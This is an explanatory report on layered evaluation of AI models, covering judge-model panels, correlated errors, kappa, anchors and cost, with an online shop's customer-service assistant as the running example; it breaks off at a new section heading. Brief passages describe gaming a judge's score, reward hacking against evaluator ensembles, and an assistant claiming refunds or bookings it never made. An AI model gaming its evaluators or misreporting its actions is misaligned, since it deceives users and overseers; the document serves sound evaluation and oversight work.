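# Layered evaluation of AI models: combining human judgement, benchmarks, judge models, reward models and consistency checks

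## What the layers are and what each one measures

Evaluating an AI model means measuring how well it does what people want. Developers evaluate a model before they release a new version, and customers do so before they rely on one. Both care about the model's target quality, such as whether its answers are correct or help the person who asked. They can seldom observe target quality directly for more than a handful of answers, so they record other evidence, such as a grader's verdict, the share of test questions the model gets right, or a score from a second model. Each source of evidence is a layer, with its own cost and errors. An evaluation stack consists of several layers and the rules for turning their results into a decision.

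Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. It handles 10,000 conversations a day, can look up orders and can issue refunds of up to $100. The shop's engineers have built a new version and the shop must decide whether to release it. Target quality means that an answer is true, follows the shop's policy and solves the customer's problem. An experienced employee could establish this for one conversation by reading it, looking up the order and perhaps calling the customer a week later. But it isn't practical to do this for 10,000 conversations a day, and the new version hasn't served any customers yet.

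### The oracle problem

Software testers have worked on the same problem since the 1970s. A test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, is any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect program behaviour. Testers call the lack of a reliable one the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. When specifications and older versions of the program don't help, the last resort is a person with a rough idea of what the program should do.

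Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester runs it on 1900 and gets "false". To tell whether that is right, the tester must already know that 1900 was not a leap year. That is easy to find out, but the correct answer to a customer's question about a late parcel might come from a policy document, the courier's database or an employee's judgement, and these can disagree.

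Psychologists also measure things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. They call such a property a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct its makers intended. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks, where the construct is often loosely defined, as with "reasoning". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes the part of the theory that matters most for a stack, which is that several measurements of one construct should share some signal from it, while each adds its own errors.

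Evaluation gets harder as models improve. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen (2025) compares the evaluator to a student who has to mark the teacher's solution.

### The five layers

A human reference judgement is a person's verdict on a model's output. For example, an employee reads the assistant's answer, checks the order and marks the answer pass or fail. Evaluators then judge other layers right or wrong by comparing them with that verdict. A human baseline measures how well people do the task themselves. To get one, the shop would send the same questions to its own staff and have somebody grade their replies. If staff pass 78% of the time, an assistant with a pass rate of 82% does better than they do, though its score might look mediocre on its own. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that readers of AI evaluations need such baselines to interpret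 the scores, and that evaluators should build and report them more rigorously.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of evidence for professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts spent an average of seven hours on each task, and their work served as the baseline. Other experts then compared that work with a model's, without being told which was which, and took over an hour per comparison. They judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be at least as good as the human ones. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, so experts disagree fairly often even in the judgements used as the reference standard.

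A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The shop might keep 300 past questions with the correct outcome for each and run every new version on them. Public benchmarks are much less informative for the shop. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* notes that a high score on GPQA Diamond, a public test of science questions, reveals little about whether an agent that cancels orders will pick the right order and wait for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer.

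When a rule can settle whether an answer is correct, an exact checker can do the scoring. This is a program such as a unit test or a proof checker. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a conversation from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An exact checker for the shop would look for a refund record of $100 or less and an identity check before the refund. It would not penalize a rude reply, because no rule covers rudeness.

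A judge model is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under judgement, C is whatever context the evaluator supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge's only evidence about the case is x and C. If an assistant tells a customer that a refund is on its way but hasn't issued one, a judge that receives only the conversation has no evidence of the fault. Some newer judges can query databases or run code before they decide, so they can check such claims, but they cost more to run.

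The contents of C also affect how well a verdict can be defended. Mughal and Bilal point out that the phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced, but not why anyone should trust it. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the verdict was not based on any specification of correct behaviour. A shop that gives its judge the refund policy can defend a disputed verdict by citing a clause, whereas a shop that doesn't can only appeal to whatever the judge model learned in training.

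A reward model produces scores that another model is trained or selected to maximise. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a model to give the preferred answer the higher score, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Because the definition depends on how the scores are used, the same model can be a judge at one time and a reward model at another. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge as a reward model when they had it choose among four GPT-5 attempts at a task.

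Consistency checks test whether answers to related questions fit together, so they need no answer key. Software testers call the required relationship a metamorphic relation. For example, the sine of π − x must equal the sine of x for any angle x. The shop can ask its assistant "May I return shoes after 20 days?" and, in a fresh conversation, "Is day 20 too late to return shoes?" If the assistant answers "yes" to both, at least one answer is wrong. But if it assumes the returns period is 14 days when it is really 30, it will answer "no" and "yes", which are consistent but both false.

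### Who does what, and at what price

Published costs for human grading vary with the expertise the task requires. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a short TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents with a person and 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts a judgement by three lay raters at about 60 cents and one by a judge model at 1.7 cents. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,069 judgements of legal work from lawyers and valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement.

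In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paid between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand single-criterion verdicts from three low-priced judge models. A classifier-like model that returns only probabilities cost them about one cent per thousand. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports a cost of one cent per thousand for exact matching.

Lay grading of a full day of the shop's conversations would cost $6,000 at 60 cents per conversation, while a judge model would cost $170 at 1.7 cents. These prices largely determine how often each layer runs. Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on every change to an agent, reading sampled transcripts weekly, and using formal human studies mainly to calibrate the judge models. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* likewise uses rules and judge models in daily development and reserves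 human evaluation for acceptance tests.

| Layer | Evidence it uses | Cost per item | How often it runs | Good for | How strongly models are optimised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference judgements | The answer, plus whatever the grader looks up | $0.08 for a short label to about $16 for expert review | Before major releases; periodically to check other layers | Setting the standard; subtle or disputed cases | Weakly, if graders see blind samples |
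| Benchmark with an exact checker | The final answer or the state of the database | About $0.00001 for scoring, plus the assistant's run | Every change | Catching regressions; facts that a rule can settle | Strongly if public, weakly if private |
| Judge model | The answer and the context supplied | $0.0004 to $0.02 | Every change; samples of live traffic | Tone, clarity, open-ended answers | Moderately if engineers tune prompts against it; very strongly if training reuses its verdicts |
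| Reward model | The question and the answer | Up to that of a judge model | Continually during training | Steering training; choosing among candidate answers | Most strongly of all |
| Consistency check | Two or more related answers | The extra answers plus a comparison | Every change; live traffic | Questions without an answer key | Weakly, unless training rewards agreement |

Developers train models against the cheaper layers in this table because training needs enormous numbers of scores. Expert judgement remains relatively undistorted by training, partly because few developers can afford to train against much of it. No layer in the table covers everything, which is the basic reason to use several.

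### Noise, bias and gaming

A score can miss target quality in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Random noise is error that changes from one measurement to the next and averages out. If 80% of the new version's answers are good and staff grade 100 of them, the pass rate will typically miss the true figure by about four points. With 10,000 graded answers, it will typically miss by 0.4 points. Some of the noise comes from the assistant itself, which may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time.

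Collecting more data does not reduce systematic bias. A judge model that relies on last year's returns policy will pass the same wrong answers whether the sample is 100 or 10,000. The software that runs the evaluation can also introduce bias. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) traced a customer-service benchmark's 94.3% success rate to a program that read the database after the scoring code had overwritten it; the corrected figure was 65.5%. A bias that raises the old and new versions' scores equally does not affect the comparison between them. Uneven biases do distort it, such as when a judge prefers long answers and the new version writes longer ones, or when somebody changes the judge's prompt between the two tests.

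Gaming means raising a layer's score without raising target quality, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose an engineer tries forty prompts for the assistant and keeps the one with the best judge score. Some of that prompt's advantage will be real, and some will come from mistakes the judge makes in its favour. Bias describes how a measure errs on a given set of answers. Gaming exploits that bias by changing the answers, so if the engineers chose the new version by a judge's scores, that judge's accuracy on the old version's answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new version's. More data from the same judge will not help, so the shop needs a measurement that played no part in the tuning.

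### How to express agreement between two layers

To find out how good a judge model is, the shop has employees grade 200 answers and runs the judge on the same 200. The results might look like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees pass | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Employees fail | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge and employees agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%, but agreement is much higher on good answers than on bad ones. Sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, is 145 of 160, or 91%. Specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails, is 25 of 40, or 62.5%, so more than a third of the bad answers would reach customers. (Papers that treat a caught error as the positive result swap the two names, so the meaning of each term depends on the paper.) Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if it accepts only correct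 behaviour (100% specificity) and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour (100% sensitivity). They note that test oracles cannot in general be both.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Employees and judge each pass 80% of answers. If they handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

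κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the employees 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0. For grades on an ordered scale, evaluators often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two levels more heavily than a disagreement of one.

Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same but 95% of the answers are good, raw agreement rises to 89% and kappa falls to 0.32. A kappa measured on one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to kappa on another. Sensitivity and specificity generalize somewhat better, provided the answers are of a similar kind.

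When layers give scores rather than verdicts, the usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores any constant gap between them. If employees give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the two never agree. Rao and Callison-Burch found a milder case in essays by language learners. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of their low-priced judges, matched the human grade on only 14% of the criteria and marked about one level too low on average, yet its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's. A judge like that could help the shop tell which of two versions is better, but it would be unreliable for deciding whether either version meets a fixed standard.

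## When several imperfect measures are better than one

A second measure is worth adding when it catches errors that the first one misses. How many it catches depends on its accuracy and on how often it goes wrong on the same answers as the first. Evaluators can usually estimate the accuracy from a sample of graded answers. They have often assumed that the two measures share few errors, but recent measurements show that judge models share many.

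### Votes and successive checks

The classic argument for combining opinions is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns voters who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. For an odd number of voters k, the majority is right with probability

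P = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of k.

Suppose three judge models each grade 80% of the shop's answers correctly. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Five such judges reach 94.2%, and nine reach 98.0%. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right about some awkward kind of question, a vote of nine is right 27% of the time.

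If an answer must pass two checks in succession before it reaches a customer, a bad answer gets through only when both checks miss it. If each check misses 20% of bad answers, and they miss independently, then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad answers get past both. With 2,000 bad answers among the shop's 10,000 a day, one check would let 400 through and two would let through 80.

Independence means that one check's mistake on an answer tells you nothing about whether the other will make a mistake too. When it fails, the miss rates no longer simply multiply. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

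joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses among the bad answers. At ρ = 0.5, the shop's two checks jointly miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of bad answers, or 240 a day, which is three times as many as if the misses were independent. At ρ = 1, both checks miss the same 20%, so the second catches nothing that the first misses. The joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the better check, so adding a second check in this arrangement can't let more bad answers through.

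It does cost something in false alarms, though. Suppose each check also flags 10% of good answers. The same formula gives the overlap between these false alarms, and the results depend on whether one flag is enough to stop an answer:

| Rule | Bad answers missed, independent errors | Good answers stopped, independent errors | Bad answers missed, correlation 0.5 | Good answers stopped, correlation 0.5 |
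|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two checks, either flag stops the answer | 4% | 19% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two checks, only two flags stop the answer | 36% | 1% | 28% | 5.5% |

With 8,000 good answers a day, the stricter rule stops 1,520 of them if errors are independent, compared with 800 for a single check. Somebody has to review those answers or the customers have to wait. Using two checks this way therefore catches more bad answers but stops more good ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each error harms the shop. A majority vote of three independent checks is attractive because it would reduce both errors, to 10.4% of bad answers missed and 2.8% of good answers stopped, but this benefit depends heavily on independence.

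### An older test of independence

Software engineers once relied on the same assumption when they calculated the reliability of systems that run more than one version of a program. They assumed that separately written versions fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. A related design controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs ran at once and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

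*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

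Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would have produced an eight-way failure only about once in five billion cases. The programs may have failed together because the students, though they worked separately, found the same parts of the problem hard. When a questionnaire asked which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

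Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Groups of programs that voted were more reliable on average than single programs. So voting can still help when nobody can guarantee independence, but the size of the benefit has to be measured.

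### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026) made that measurement for judge models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

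For any two judges, the correlation φ between their errors is 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same pairs and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average over all 36 combinations of two judges was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey sampling, where it expresses how much less a pollster learns from ten members of one household than from ten strangers:

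effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula calculates how many independent judges would reduce noise as much as a panel of k correlated judges. If the k judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation φ, their average error has variance σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). For Kohli's panel of nine judges, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

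| Judges in the panel | Effective votes at φ = 0.1 | Effective votes at φ = 0.2 | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

As a panel grows, its number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between judges. At the correlation Kohli reports, a panel of similar judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones, however large it was. Halving the correlation does more than adding any number of judges.

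The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine judges who voted independently but had the same individual error patterns at each of three levels of difficulty. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real judges were often wrong on the same pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time rather than the predicted 0.02%, so an evaluator who treats a unanimous panel as near-certain would be badly overconfident.

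Some pairs are harder than others, but this explains only a little of the overlap, at least if human disagreement is a fair measure of difficulty. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, which keeps the effect of difficulty and removes everything else the judges have in common. The average correlation fell to 0.06. Some pairs may be hard for language models in ways that people don't notice, but for an evaluator that is another kind of shared error.

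The pattern held on two further sets of 1,000 items with human labels, and on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers:

| Task | Effective votes of nine judges | Effective votes of ten people | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
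| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | – | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

People did about twice as well as the models on this measure. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found them worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor because the most common human label counted as correct, even if it reflected a shared misconception. Still, people's errors were far from independent too, and a shop that asks ten employees to grade the same answer should not expect as much information as ten independent votes would give.

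More complex ways of combining the votes made little difference. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without correct labels. It lowered accuracy on the main test to 70.7%, probably because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy even when judges share the same errors. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2%. Across all four tasks, the best result from either method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI. All of these methods recombine the same nine verdicts, whereas correcting a judge's scores with a sample of human grades adds new information.

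### When a panel still helps

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for panels. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three small models of the time: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did (a kappa of 0.763 against 0.627). The panel's ranking of chatbots also correlated more closely with the public's (0.917 against 0.817), and it cost less than a seventh as much to run.

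Kohli reconciles the two results by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, while the nine-judge study compared it with the best. Voting cancels out the quirks of individual judges, so a panel beats its typical member, but it also dilutes the vote of an unusually good judge with those of weaker judges that make the same errors. This explanation is mostly right but understates the earlier result. Verga and colleagues also report each member's scores, and their panel beat its best member on two of three sets of factual questions and on the chatbot ranking. The margins on the questions were small (0.763 against 0.749 on one set and 0.906 against 0.902 on the other).

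The tasks may account for some of the remaining difference. In the factual tests, the judges saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer contained it. Mistakes in this matching are more likely to be peculiar to one judge than to come from a shared misunderstanding. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of such a quirk, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also reduced the judges' bias towards their own answers. On one set of questions, every model that served as a judge inflated its own score more than the other judges did, and a vote across models from three developers dilutes that bias.

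Panels are also useful when an evaluator lacks the graded answers needed to find out which judge is best. The best judge for one task may be mediocre at another, and using a panel of three reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. An evaluator who already has 200 graded answers can test the candidates, and a good single judge may then match the panel at a third of the cost.

Larger panels add very little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three collections of human-labelled items that Kohli used. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, slightly less than Kohli's nine judges.

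However, the count depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose 60% of the shop's employees would call an answer good, 30% would call it acceptable and 10% would call it bad. Kohli's formula treats "acceptable" and "bad" as equally wrong. But if the shop wants to know how opinion divides, a panel that splits its votes between "good" and "acceptable" is more informative than one that splits them between "good" and "bad". Li and colleagues therefore asked how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the division of human opinion as closely as the panel did, and found that it was between 2.3 and 3.8. They estimate that an unlimited supply of similar judges would add at most about 6%. They also measured how varied the judges' errors were, which gave between 4.2 and 6.5. This last figure is a weaker guide to the quality of the panel's verdicts, because varied errors are useful only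 if they cancel in the average.

Choosing members carefully improved panels more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. On all three collections, and on a fourth containing online comments that people had rated for toxicity, some substitution improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the errors 25% to 56% more varied. The judges removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strongest judges largely duplicated one another, so a weaker judge with different faults was more useful.

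These gains are probably overstated. The researchers searched thousands of possible panels and scored them on the same items they used for the search. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is also only one item in a thousand. A team that tries this should choose the panel using half of its graded answers and test it on the other half.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models also share errors on tasks other than judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guesses among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same architecture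 agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). They compared models only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more capable groups made mistakes that were more alike. If that continues, panels will become less useful as their members improve. The low effective vote count of Li and colleagues' newer judges is consistent with this trend.

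Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend, but not all of it. When a key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer, and the evaluator will record a shared mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on simple curated statements, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, where labelling mistakes are very rare. The models' errors still had a correlation of 0.28.

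Shared errors also distort a judge's scores for a single model. A judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In one example from Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. The shop would have this problem if it picked its assistant and its judge from the same family.

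### What the judges' own scores cannot reveal

A panel's scores don't show how much error its members share. Many systems treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign and send those answers to a person. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows what this check can and can't detect.

Write judge j's error on an answer as c + uⱼ, where c is the part that all the judges share and uⱼ is that judge's own. (A judge may also be harsher or kinder than others across the board, but calibration can remove that.) If the parts are independent and the J judges are equally noisy, then

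variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among judges depends only on their individual errors, which averaging reduces anyway. Averaging does not reduce the error they share, and their disagreement does not reveal it. A panel that disagrees more can therefore be more accurate. For example, if a panel of four judges has a shared error variance of 4 and an individual error variance of 1, its disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance of its average is 4.25. If a second panel of four has a shared variance of 0.1 and an individual variance of 4, its disagreement is 3 but the error variance of its average is only 1.1.

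Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can extract the judges' shared error from their scores. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. Suppose h is any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Adding h to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error on that answer leaves every score unchanged, along with anything an evaluator could calculate from the scores. But the shared error has changed, so an evaluator can't tell from the scores which version of it is correct.

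Two answers from the shop's assistant make this concrete. Three judges score them out of ten:

| | Scores from the three judges | Quality in the first account | Errors in the first account | Quality in the second account | Errors in the second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 0, −1, +1 | 6 | +2, +1, +3 |
| Answer B | 6, 7, 5 | 6 | 0, +1, −1 | 8 | −2, −1, −3 |

In the first account, answer A is better and the judges make small individual errors. In the second, answer B is better, but all three judges are impressed by A's confident tone and put off by B's admission that the parcel is lost. Each judge's errors average zero in both accounts, and the scores and the disagreement between judges are identical, but the true ranking is reversed. Neither more judges of the same kind nor more answers would help the shop tell which account is true.

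An anchor, a measurement from outside the panel, can help. In the shop's case, an employee could look up the orders and grade both answers. Knight and Leveson's anchor was a 28th program. Without it, a case on which all 27 programs gave the same wrong output would have looked like a success.

Anchors have errors too, and these can look like errors that the judges share. If the employee grades an answer one point too low, every judge appears one point more generous than it is. If the panel's average error is ē and the employee's error is η, the panel's average grade differs from the employee's by ē − η. The variance of this difference is Var(ē) + Var(η) when the two errors are uncorrelated, so noisier grades from the employee make the judges look less accurate.

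Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors. For each answer, take the gap between the panel and the first anchor and multiply it by the gap between the panel and the second:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

If the three errors average zero and are unrelated, the last three terms average out over many answers, leaving the average of ē², which is the variance of the panel's error. If that variance is 1 and each employee's is 0.5, the shop would estimate 1.5 with one employee and the correct figure of 1 with two. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of a true value of 0.625, however noisy the anchors were.

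The method assumes that the errors are unrelated, but real anchors can violate this assumption and bias the estimate in either direction. If two employees learned the refund policy from the same misleading handbook, the term η₁η₂ does not average to zero, and the shop attributes the employees' shared mistake to the judges. If a confident tone sways both an employee and the judges, the term ēη₁ makes the estimate too low, and the panel looks better than it is. The second case is more dangerous because it hides the error the anchor is meant to detect.

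Afrin and Shihab tested the two-anchor idea on real models, using two anchor models from different families. The two ranked answers to school mathematics problems only moderately alike (a correlation of 0.42), and on open-ended questions they tended towards opposite rankings (−0.21). The researchers also used the idea to derive a formal guarantee about the size of a panel's error. With 80 pairs of answers the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. For now, the two-anchor calculation is more helpful for thinking about what anchors must be like than as a routine measurement. The researchers recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model. Shared error matters even more when developers select answers by their scores, because it is the part of the error that such selection can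 exploit.

### Which differences between layers help

Easy ways of varying judge models do little to make their errors more independent. When Kohli changed the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels and the randomness of the models' output, the panel stayed at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different developers helps slightly. Judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, but the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

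Gorbett and colleagues explain why lowering the correlation between models' errors may help little. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors in their data, and each model's own error rate accounts for the rest. In the shop's case, adding a second judge that misses 20% of bad answers and has a correlation of 0.3 with the first would leave 8.8% of bad answers undetected. A second judge that misses only 10% would leave 8.0%, even at a correlation of 0.5.

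In the same study, probes of the models' internals made fewer joint errors than the models' written verdicts (9% against 13%), but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the verdicts, so reading the same model in a different way did not provide an independent judgement.

A second measure is much more promising when it has access to different evidence about the case. Suppose that in 300 of the shop's 2,000 bad answers, the assistant promises a refund that it never issues. A judge that reads only the conversation misses all 300, along with 100 other bad answers, or 20% in total. A second judge with the same input and accuracy will also miss the 300. Even if its other misses are independent of the first judge's, the two together still miss about 306, or 15%. An exact checker that looks for the refund in the database catches those 300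 and nothing else. On its own, it misses 85% of bad answers, but combined with the first judge, it leaves only 100 undetected, or 5%. It helps more than the second judge because it catches the 300 bad answers that both judges miss.

Combining layers that work differently helps for a similar reason. A confident tone can sway a judge model, and perhaps an employee, but it has no effect on a program that compares two numbers. However, that program will reject a correct refund recorded in an unexpected format, which a judge or an employee would accept. The studies of correlated error above mostly compare models with other models, so this argument rests more on how the layers work than on measured correlations between them. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better. A shop can measure how much its own layers' errors overlap by having someone thoroughly investigate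 a few hundred answers and counting how often each pair of layers misses the same bad ones.

The layers also need to rely on different data and instructions. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so an error in it would have gone into every program. The shop could easily have the same problem. If an engineer misreads the returns policy, writes the misreading into the exact checker and pastes it into the judge's prompt, both layers will approve the same wrong refunds. Employees who grade the refunds will catch the error only if they work from the policy itself rather than the engineer's summary.

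## Collecting human judgements and human baselines

Employees who grade answers make mistakes too, even when they work from the refund policy. They get tired, they like some answers for the wrong reasons, and they sometimes lack the time or knowledge to tell whether an answer is right. A careful procedure limits these errors and leaves a record the shop can use to estimate their size.

### Writing the question and the rubric

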